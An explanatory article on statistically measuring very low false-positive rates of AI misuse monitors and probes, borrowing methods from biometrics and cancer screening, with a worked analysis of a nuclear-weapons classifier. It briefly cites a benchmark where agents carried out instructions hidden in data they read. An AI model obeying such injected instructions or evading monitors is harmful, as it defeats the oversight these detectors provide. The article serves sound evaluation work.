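# Measuring misuse detectors at very low false-positive rates: methods from biometrics and cancer screening

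## What a false-positive rate measures and why it must be so small

A misuse detector, or monitor, is a program that watches an AI system's traffic and flags conversations in which someone appears to seek harmful help, such as with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The system may then cut off the answer, pass the conversation to a slower and more accurate detector, or queue it for a human reviewer. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, a detector's usefulness depends heavily on its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases that it flags. Developers now publish rates well below one percent, and rates that small are hard to measure. Researchers in biometrics and cancer screening have worked on the same problem for decades. A fingerprint or face matcher must almost never accept a stranger, and a cancer test for people without symptoms must seldom send a healthy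 person for further examination.

### From a conversation to a flag

Some detectors are language models that read the conversation and return a grade. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that gives a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token. The system flags the session at the first token whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens first, so that one odd word does not flag the session. Either way, the system in effect compares the highest score in the conversation with the threshold.

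Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 exchanges that contain misuse and 100,000 benign ones, and counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign | 50 (false positives) | 99,950 (true negatives) | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of misuse that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The FPR is 50 out of 100,000, or 0.05%. Specificity is the share of benign cases that the detector does not flag, here 99.95%, and equals one minus the FPR. Each of these rates uses a single row of the table, so the mix of misuse and benign cases in the test does not affect it. The share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 130, uses both rows and falls as misuse becomes rarer. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR. The recall and FPR at a given threshold are the detector's operating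 point.

Biometrics and medicine have their own names for these quantities:

| | AI monitors | Biometrics | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negative case | benign exchange or session | comparison of two different people | person without the disease |
| Share of negatives wrongly flagged | false-positive rate | false match rate (FMR) | 1 − specificity |
| Share of positives caught | recall, true-positive rate | 1 − false non-match rate (FNMR) | sensitivity |
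| Share of positives missed | 1 − recall | false non-match rate | 1 − sensitivity |

In biometrics, a "positive" is a match, so a false positive lets a stranger in, whereas a false positive from a misuse detector hinders an innocent user, but the statistics are the same. The older terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are easier to misunderstand. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) pointed out in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* that some authors called a wrongful match a "false rejection" and others called it a "false acceptance".

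### How small the rate has to be

How low a test's FPR must be depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two examples from the World Health Organization, which accepts a specificity of 70% (an FPR of 30%) for community tuberculosis screening but asks for 97% (an FPR of 3%) from rapid COVID-19 tests. A misuse detector needs a much lower FPR because it checks so many exchanges. On a service that handles ten million benign exchanges a day, an FPR of 1% means 100,000 false flags daily, and an FPR of 0.05% still means 5,000. Depending on the system, each false flag blocks the answer to a paying customer's ordinary question or gives a reviewer another exchange to read. Cunningham and colleagues write that an earlier version of their system refused 0.38% of production traffic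 and added 23% to computing costs, which limited where it could be deployed.

Biometric targets are stricter still. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for online login, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, but only recommend a false non-match rate under 5%, since a rejected user can try again. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than 1 in 50,000 with a fingerprint and less than 1 in 1,000,000 with a face. Multi-cancer blood tests, which look for signs of many tumour types in one sample, have an FPR of about 0.5%. Published operating points for AI monitors mostly lie between 0.05% and 1%. The newer system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of live traffic, and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compares probes for chemical and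 biological misuse at a 1% FPR.

### Why accuracy and the area under the curve mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is nearly useless at these rates. The detector in the first table is right 99.93% of the time, but one that never flags anything would be right 99.90% of the time on the same cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, fixes this problem but still penalizes false positives too little. If the FPR rose from 0.05% to 1%, false flags would rise from 50 to 1,000, but balanced accuracy would fall only from 90.0% to 89.5%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, raises the same objection to both measures.

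Machine-learning papers more often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against FPR at every threshold. This area, called AUROC or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It is also the average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. Many operators could use only the part of the curve below an FPR of 0.1%, which is one thousandth of the range being averaged.

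Two invented detectors make the consequence concrete. For both, the scores of benign cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A gives misuse cases scores with mean 3.68 and standard deviation 2; detector B gives them scores with mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.5. When both groups are normal, the area has a closed form, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives as

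AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive cases, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the negative cases. Both detectors come out at 0.95. To hold the FPR at 0.1%, either one needs a threshold of 3.09, the point that one benign score in a thousand exceeds. For detector A that threshold lies a little below the average misuse score, and 62% of misuse clears it. For detector B it lies two and a half standard deviations above the average misuse score, and almost nothing does.

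| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the full ROC curve | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 88% | 87% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 75% | 17% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 62% | 0.6% |
| Standardized partial area, FPR 0 to 10% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Area on a logarithmic axis, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Detector B very reliably ranks typical misuse above typical benign traffic, but it never scores any misuse above the strangest benign cases. Detector A misses some misuse and gives the rest very high scores. A tester who looked only at the area under the ROC curve, or only at the detection rate at an FPR of 10%, would judge the two detectors equal.

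*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real probe similar to detector B. The paper tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an AI agent reads. One probe reached an area of 0.92, but with its threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the area refers to single attempts and the detection count to cases of ten attempts each. Still, missing all 38 cases is strong evidence that the probe performs poorly at that threshold.

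The last two rows of the table contain the usual remedies. The first is a partial area, which covers only a chosen range of FPRs. The standardized version rescales the result so that guessing again gives 0.5 and perfection 1. This separates the two detectors, though less than one might hope, since 99% of the range from 0 to 10% lies above an FPR of 0.1%. The second remedy is to use a logarithmic FPR axis, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as the step from 1% to 10%. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses an area of this kind between 0.1% and 10%, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as a less noisy measure of performance at low FPRs. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the evaluator has to choose where it begins. If it begins at 0.1%, the area does not measure how a detector meant to run at 0.05% performs at that rate. Biometric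 testers have long drawn the whole curve this way. Their detection error trade-off (DET) plot puts both error rates on logarithmic axes, and the example in Mansfield and Wayman extends down to a false match rate of 0.0001%.

The choice of measure can change which detector looks best. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three language-model monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign single requests about hacking. The probe had the largest full area, 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957, but all three language models had a larger partial area up to 10% FPR, 0.877 to 0.893 against the probe's 0.867. The gaps are only about one to three times the standard errors of the individual figures, so chance could account for some of them. He and colleagues' training method raised the full area by less than one percentage point from a baseline of 97.4%, closing about a third of the remaining gap, but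 it raised recall at 1% FPR by 35.55% relative to the baseline. Gao found that full area and performance at low FPR can move in opposite directions. Training a probe on the partial area up to 10% lowered its full area from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at the 10% setting from 78% to 81%, with fewer false positives. That run was exploratory, and the same method aimed at 5% made recall worse, so it doesn't support a general rule for training. It does show that a detector with a larger full area won't necessarily do better at low false-positive rates.

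### The unit of counting

An FPR is a share of something, and testers of AI monitors differ on what. They may count single messages, exchanges (a prompt together with the model's reply), whole sessions or users. The same detector has a different FPR under each of these, because a benign session gets through untouched only if every exchange in it does. If a session has n exchanges, each with a false-positive rate p, and the errors are independent, the share of benign sessions with at least one false flag is

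1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05% and n = 200, which is plausible for a long session with a coding agent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over ten such sessions the chance rises to 63%, so even this low per-exchange rate produces false flags for most heavy users.

Real errors are not independent. If a toxicology student's first question trips the detector, the second probably will too, since the subject has not changed. According to Gao, the session rate lies between p and n × p whatever the dependence, which in this example means between 0.05% and 10%, and where it falls depends on how the false flags cluster. An average benign session collects n × p = 0.1 false flags however they cluster. Dividing that by the average number of false flags in a session that has any gives the share of sessions affected. If the flags arrive ten to a session, 1% of sessions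 are affected. If they are independent, the average is 1.05 and the share is the 9.5% from before. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and the true rate may be many times lower. To measure it, the tester has to run the detector over complete sessions, because isolated exchanges don't show how the flags cluster.

Biometrics gives the two counts separate names. The false match rate is measured over single comparisons. The false accept rate is measured over transactions, in the wording that the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) takes from the international vocabulary. One transaction may allow several attempts, so a stranger with three tries at a door gets in if any one of them succeeds. The current testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), covers the two kinds of rate in separate clauses. Apple's fingerprint figures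 show how the risk builds up. The chance of a wrongful unlock is below 1 in 50,000 with one finger enrolled, but as much as 1 in 10,000 with five, which is exactly the upper limit n × p. Mansfield and Wayman warn that averaging over attempts instead of over users tilts the result toward the heaviest users. The same problem applies to AI traffic, where an exchange-level FPR mostly reflects long sessions.

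Some developers of AI monitors have begun to count false positives by session. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that the probe flags at most 1% or 5% of benign validation sessions, because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise fine session. For a session of 200 independent exchanges, the 5% limit corresponds to about 0.026% per exchange, which is stricter than the 0.05% per exchange that others report. An operator who wanted to disturb no more than 1% of such sessions would need a false-positive rate of roughly 0.005% per exchange, or 1 in 20,000. That rate is between NIST's requirement for biometric login and Apple's figure for a single fingerprint.

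## How many benign examples a claimed rate requires

The smallest test that can support a claim that a detector's false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000 exchanges uses about 60,000 benign exchanges and produces no false flags. To know the rate to within about 30%, the operator needs about 600,000. Both figures come from rules that biometric testers have used for more than twenty years. The rules assume that test cases are independent, which is seldom true of real test sets, so the numbers in this section are minimums.

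### A test with no errors: the rule of three

Suppose a detector wrongly flags each benign case with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n cases without a false flag is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean test is very unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against large values of p. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

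(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a detector flags none of n benign cases, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its FPR is at most about 3/n. For 300 cases, that limit is 1%. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, compares the two at n = 10, where the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, and considers the rule good enough from about n = 30. For other confidence levels, the 3 becomes 2.3 (90%), 4.6 (99%) or 6.9 (99.9%).

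Doctors faced this problem before AI developers did. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that observing no events does not mean there is no risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the warning to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Even after a hundred operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be 3%.

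The 95% limit will sometimes be wrong. In one simulated task from *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), the true probability of success is exactly 1 in 70, or 1.43%. None of 256 independent runs succeeded, which had only a 2.5% chance of happening. The rule of three would have put the upper limit at 1.17%, below the true rate. A tester who relies on the rule can expect such an error up to one time in twenty.

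A test that permits no false flags is also hard to pass. A detector whose FPR is exactly 0.05% has only a 5% chance of producing no false flags on 6,000 benign cases. To pass four times out of five, a detector would need a true rate of about 0.004%, roughly one-thirteenth of the rate the developer wants to claim. The developer can address this by using a larger test that permits a few false flags. The following table gives the number of benign cases needed to support a claim of "at most 0.05%" with 95% confidence, for several numbers of permitted false flags. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

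| False flags permitted | Benign cases needed | True rate at which a detector passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 0.009% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 0.019% |
| 10 | 34,000 | 0.024% |
| 30 | 81,000 | 0.032% |

A developer who expects a rate of about 0.02% should therefore plan for at least 21,000 cases, although 6,000 could be enough with luck. The developer also has to choose the row before testing. Someone who starts with 6,000 cases, sees one false flag, and then adds cases until the detector passes has had more than one chance to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

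*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result changes the odds between two hypotheses, to tests in which a model gives no harmful answer. The same arithmetic works for false flags. If the true false-positive rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run of 520 benign prompts, meaning one with no false flags, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a 44% chance. To cut the odds by a factor of twenty, a tester needs n ≈ 3 / (0.001 × 0.5), or about 6,000 clean prompts. That is twice what the rule of three requires for an upper limit of 0.1%, because a clean run is also fairly unlikely at 0.05%.

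### A test with errors: the rule of 30

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but an operator staffing a review queue wants an estimate of the rate itself. The precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on the number of false flags in the test. If a test produces k false flags on average, the count varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative uncertainty is about 1/√k. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.645/√30 is 0.30. After 30 false flags, the tester can therefore be 90% confident that the true rate is within about 30% of the observed rate. For 30 false flags in 3,000 benign examples, the range is 0.7% to 1.3%.

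Mansfield and Wayman credit this rule of 30 to George Doddington, who worked on speaker recognition, the identification of people by their voices. Iyer traces it to *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, by Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues (2000). Both rules have since entered the international standard. An earlier edition, which Iyer quotes, required enough attempts to satisfy whichever of the two applied. In the 2021 edition they are in an informative annex, with a passage on how many comparisons a claimed error rate needs, according to the contents list published by the German standards institute DIN.

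To plan a test, the developer divides 3 or 30 by the rate to be claimed:

| Claimed rate | Benign cases, no false flags (rule of three, 95% confidence) | Benign cases, about 30 false flags (rule of 30, 90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million |

Test sets for AI monitors are often too small to establish the false-positive rates that matter. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with language models on 750 benign hacking requests. Even with no false positives, that set could support a claimed rate of only 0.4%, and their main test set, which has 3,454 sessions without harmful content, could support about 0.09%. Neither is large enough to establish the 0.05% that operators report from live traffic.

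Iyer warns against reading the rule of 30 as a reason to keep testing until 30 errors turn up. The tester then cannot know the size of the test beforehand, and for a very good detector it could become enormous. Iyer instead sets the size from the target rate and accepts whatever number of errors results. If the detector is better than its target, there will be fewer than 30 errors and the estimate will be less precise in relative terms, but the upper limit will be lower.

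Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many errors, because the number of errors needed grows with the square of the precision. Mansfield and Wayman give 11 errors for a margin of 50% and 260 for a margin of 10%, both with 90% confidence; Iyer's figure for the 10% margin is 276. At 95% confidence, Iyer's table gives 50 errors for the 30% margin, so a 0.05% claim would need 100,000 benign cases instead of 60,000. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%. A fixed absolute margin makes little sense for rare events, because plus or minus 0.1 percentage points would be excellent for a rate of 10% but useless for a rate of 0.05%. Mansfield and Wayman note that beyond some point more trials no longer help, because the error from an unrepresentative choice of people or surroundings exceeds the error from a small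 sample.

Industry sometimes demands far more than the rule of three. Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements*, which apply to the cameras and fingerprint readers that unlock Windows computers, set the number of comparisons at

1 / (1 − confidence) × 1 / (false accept rate).

Microsoft's formula requires 2.5 million comparisons to support a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000 at 96% confidence. A test with no false accepts would need only 322,000 comparisons for the same confidence. Microsoft gives no derivation, but a device exactly at the limit would produce an average of 25 false accepts in 2.5 million comparisons, close to the 30 errors required by the rule of 30. Microsoft gets these comparisons from only 2,237 biometric samples by comparing each one with all the others. Because the comparisons share samples, they are not independent, and the true confidence is lower than the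 formula implies.

### Intervals near zero

A published rate is of little use without a confidence interval, and two of the most common ways of computing one fail when errors are rare. Each method below is meant to produce a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

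p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no false flags, the estimated rate p̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The bootstrap has the same problem. It draws n cases at random from the test set, with replacement, calculates the rate, repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results. If the test set has no false flags, neither does any resample, so the spread is zero.

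Wilson's interval avoids the problem by computing the standard error from the possible true rate p instead of the observed one. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. When there are no false flags, the upper end is the solution of p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is

p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, which is why statisticians call it exact. The upper end of the 95% interval is the false-positive rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of false flags or fewer is 2.5%. With no false flags in n benign examples, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which again gives the rule of three.

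A Bayesian interval is a further option. It starts from a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the data. Applied to two invented tests of 10,000 benign cases, the methods give the following 95% intervals:

| Method | No false flags | 5 false flags (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 0 to 0 | 0.006% to 0.094% |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0.01% to 0.10% |
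| Wilson | 0 to 0.038% | 0.021% to 0.117% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.037% | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.0003% to 0.037% | 0.022% to 0.117% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true scores. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval for large samples.) With 100 questions and true scores drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower for rare events. McGrath and Burke calculated that with 600 cases, the normal interval contains the true rate in only 45% of tests when that rate is 0.1%, and in under 6% when it is 0.01%. This happens because the interval shrinks to zero width when a test produces no errors, and a test of 600 cases at a rate of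 0.1% has a 55% chance of producing none.

Statisticians agree that the normal interval should not be used here, but they disagree about what should replace it. The argument for Clopper–Pearson is that its interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while Wilson's coverage can drop below 95% for some rates. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. It adds that the binomial distribution, unlike most statistical models, often describes the data exactly rather than approximately, so an exact method's guarantee can hold in practice.

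The argument against Clopper–Pearson is that its intervals are wider than necessary. According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), their coverage exceeds the nominal level for almost every true rate. Thulin puts the extra width at about 1/n for large samples. For a relative margin of 40% around a rate of 0.1%, McGrath and Burke report that Clopper–Pearson needs 34,000 cases and Wilson 25,000. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Clopper–Pearson only when caution is essential and describes Wilson as a good choice otherwise.

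The dispute matters less for false-positive claims, because an operator worries about the upper end of the interval, where the two methods nearly coincide, as the table shows. With no errors, Wilson's upper limit is even slightly higher than the two-sided exact one. Clopper–Pearson's extra width lies almost entirely below the estimate, and Wilson's worst failures at very small rates are also at the lower end. For example, if the true rate is 1 in 60,000 and a test of 10,000 cases happens to contain one false flag, Wilson's interval begins just above the true rate. The interval misses the true rate, but the error makes the detector look worse than it is. Either method will do for an upper limit, but the exact one-sided limit has guaranteed coverage and a simple formula.

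*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using upper limits at all. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious limit can cause problems when used in later calculations. Suppose an operator has seen no false flags in 3,000 sessions and expects a million benign sessions a month. Planning for the 0.1% limit means hiring reviewers for 1,000 false flags a month. If all rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian average is 1 in 3,002, or about 330 flags. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that from the same data. The paper acknowledges that such neutral priors can conflict and recommends using real prior knowledge. That suits an operator's internal planning, but an upper limit is easier to check in a published claim, where the reader may not share the developer's prior.

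Alfano and colleagues tested six monitors on 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, using thresholds fixed beforehand on other data. One language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none of the sessions. They report its false-positive rate as 0.00% ± 0.00, where the second number is the bootstrap standard error. In the table's caption, they warn that zero error does not mean zero risk and give the upper end of the Wilson interval, 0.12%, so a rate of one session in a thousand is still compatible with the result. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.09%, and by that rule, a claim of 0.05% would have required nearly twice as many benign sessions.

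A plus-or-minus error is nearly as misleading when there is only a single flag. At the looser of the two threshold settings, another language model, Kimi K3, flagged one session, and the table lists 0.03% ± 0.03. The Wilson interval for one flag in 3,217 sessions is 0.005% to 0.18%. Its upper limit is well above the 0.06% a reader might infer from the table, or the 0.09% they would get by doubling the error. Intervals this close to zero extend much further above the estimate than below it, which a single plus-or-minus figure can't show. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) is a better model for reporting. For a security filter with no false positives in 10,000 cases, it gives the Wilson upper limit of 0.038% and restricts the claim to the kind of input tested.

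### Telling two detectors apart

Developers often want to know whether a new detector has a lower FPR than the old one. That takes more data than measuring either rate alone, because both estimates are uncertain. The standard calculation fixes a significance level, usually 5%, and a power, the probability that the test will find a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and two separate sets of benign cases, the number needed per detector is

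n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.05% and p₂ = 0.10%, this comes to about 47,000 benign cases per detector, or 94,000 in all. One detector would produce about 24 false flags and the other about 47. A test set of a few thousand cases is too small to detect even this twofold difference, which would double a review team's work.

Running both detectors on the same cases helps. The first saving is obvious, since one set of 47,000 now serves for both. A further saving arises if the detectors tend to stumble over the same cases. A benign question about nerve agents that both of them flag contains no information about which is better, and neither does a recipe that both leave alone. Only the cases on which they disagree count. If the detectors disagree on a share d of the benign cases and their rates differ by δ, the number needed is about

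n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

| Share of the better detector's false flags that the worse one also makes | Benign cases on which they disagree | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 47,000 |
| Half | 0.10% | 31,000 |
| All | 0.05% | 16,000 |

Pairing can thus reduce the total from 94,000 cases to between 16,000 and 47,000. The developer won't know the overlap until both detectors have run, but two detectors trained on similar data probably share many of their difficult cases. Pairing requires only the computing time for a second run, so there is little reason not to do it.

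The usual test for such paired results is McNemar's, which *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* also names as the natural choice. If the two detectors have equal false-positive rates, each disagreement is equally likely to go against either one. The test gives the probability, under equal rates, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With five disagreements, even a five-to-none split has a probability of 6%, counting both directions, so no result can reach the 5% significance level. With six disagreements, a six-to-none split can reach it, with a probability of 3%.

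On SWE-chat, at the stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' own probe flagged three of 3,217 sessions (0.09%), while GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none. If the two detectors had the same false-positive rate, all three flags would still come from one detector a quarter of the time, so this is no evidence that the language model is better. At the looser setting, the probe flagged 18 sessions and GLM-5.3 Flash again flagged none. With equal rates, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times, so the difference is real for sessions of this kind. The paper prints the lowest rate in each column in bold, and a reader comparing 0.00 with 0.09 could easily miss its explanation that bold marks the best estimate, not a significant difference.

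### A worked case: the nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier is for conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists had spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic based the classifier on that list.

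The agency could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and produced no false positives, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

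Anthropic did not state how many of the prompts were benign, but the three percentages determine the share. Without false positives, every error is a missed harmful prompt. Errors make up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so if h is the harmful share,

0.052 × h = 0.038, and h = 0.73.

About 27% of the prompts were therefore benign, which is 81 out of 300. The counts must be whole numbers, which narrows the estimate further. Eleven missed prompts would imply a total below 300, and thirteen would imply about 340. Twelve missed prompts would fit a total of 312 to 319, of which 79 to 90 were benign.

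By the rule of three, no false positives in 81 benign prompts gives an upper limit of 3/81, or 3.7%. For any number of benign prompts from 79 to 90, the limit lies between 3.3% and 3.8%. The test therefore can't rule out that the classifier flags nearly 4% of benign conversations about nuclear subjects. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81 prompts. To support a claim of 0.05%, the test would have needed about 6,000 benign prompts, roughly seventy times as many. The detection rate is better supported because nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Twelve misses among roughly 230 give a 95% interval from 91% to 97%.

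The calculation assumes that the three percentages describe the same set of prompts and that FedScoop's figure is the size of that set. It also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful, since Anthropic generated them from examples that the NNSA had supplied. Variations on a few examples provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. The last assumption is that the developers did not tune the classifier on the prompts that produced the final figures. Anthropic describes a repeated cycle of testing, feedback from the NNSA and refinement. If the same prompts were used in more than one round, a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on new prompts. If either of the last two assumptions is wrong, the true limit would be above 4%.

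Anthropic called these results preliminary but said they suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to support that conclusion, and the classifier did raise false flags once it was running on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running.

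The true false-positive rate on the synthetic prompts could still have been zero, despite the false flags in real conversations. Anthropic attributes those flags to real conversations being more varied than the synthetic prompts, which were clearly harmful or clearly benign. A larger set of equally clear prompts might therefore have missed the problem too. Anthropic did not publish the number of false flags or the number of benign conversations screened, and both are needed to calculate a false-positive rate for live traffic.

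## Why related test cases count for less

Biometric testers seldom have as many independent trials as the rule of three and the rule of 30 require, because each independent trial needs new people. Like Microsoft, they get more trials by comparing everyone with everyone else, but these related comparisons provide less information than the same number of independent ones. AI test sets have the same weakness when their prompts share a template, a user or a code repository.

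### How 245 people yield 29,890 comparisons

A tester with one fingerprint from each of N people can form N(N − 1)/2 different pairs, and each pair tests whether the matcher confuses two different people. For 245 people, that gives 245 × 244/2 = 29,890 comparisons. If none is a false match, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the false-match rate at 3/29,890, or 0.01%, which just supports a claim of 1 in 10,000. With 775 people there are 299,925 comparisons, enough by the same reasoning to support a claim of 1 in 100,000.

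The reasoning fails because each person appears in 244 comparisons. Li, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Second-Level Partition for Estimating FAR Confidence Intervals in Biometric Systems*, explain the problem using three people, A, B and C. The comparisons of A with B and A with C both depend on A. If A's print resembles many others, both are more likely to produce a false match, and so are A's other 242 comparisons.

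To keep every comparison independent, a tester would have to use each person only once. That would leave 122 comparisons and an upper limit of 3/122, or 2.5%. Mansfield and Wayman advise against discarding the rest, because the full set gives an unbiased estimate with less uncertainty than the independent pairs alone. The comparisons among the 245 people are therefore equivalent to somewhere between 122 and 29,890 independent ones, and the tester has to determine the number.

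### The variance of a shared-subject rate

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of an observed false match rate when testers compare all N people with one another:

Variance = 2V / (N(N − 1)) + 4(N − 2)C / (N(N − 1)).

V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between two pairs that have one person in common. The first term is the usual variance for N(N − 1)/2 independent comparisons. The second term is there because each comparison shares a person with 2(N − 2) others, which is 486 others in a test of 245 people. Writing r for the correlation C/V, the formula becomes

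Variance = (variance if independent) × [1 + 2(N − 2)r].

Dividing the number of comparisons by the term in brackets gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would be equally precise. Even a tiny correlation matters, because the formula multiplies it by 486. For the 29,890 comparisons, the effective sample size is about 20,000 if r = 0.001 and 5,100 if r = 0.01. At the largest possible value, r = 0.5, it is 122, the same as if the tester had used each person in only one comparison.

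Under the formula, the effective size also grows more slowly than the number of comparisons as people are added. In a large test it approaches N/(4r), which is proportional to N, while the number of comparisons grows roughly with N². At r = 0.01, going from 245 to 490 people quadruples the comparisons but raises the effective size only from 5,100 to 11,100.

To estimate C, the tester takes each pair of comparisons that share a person, multiplies their deviations from the average rate, and averages the products. Alternatively, the tester can use the jackknife, leaving out one person at a time and recording how much the overall rate changes. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical variances. They then put the variance into Wilson's interval, using the effective sample size instead of the raw count.

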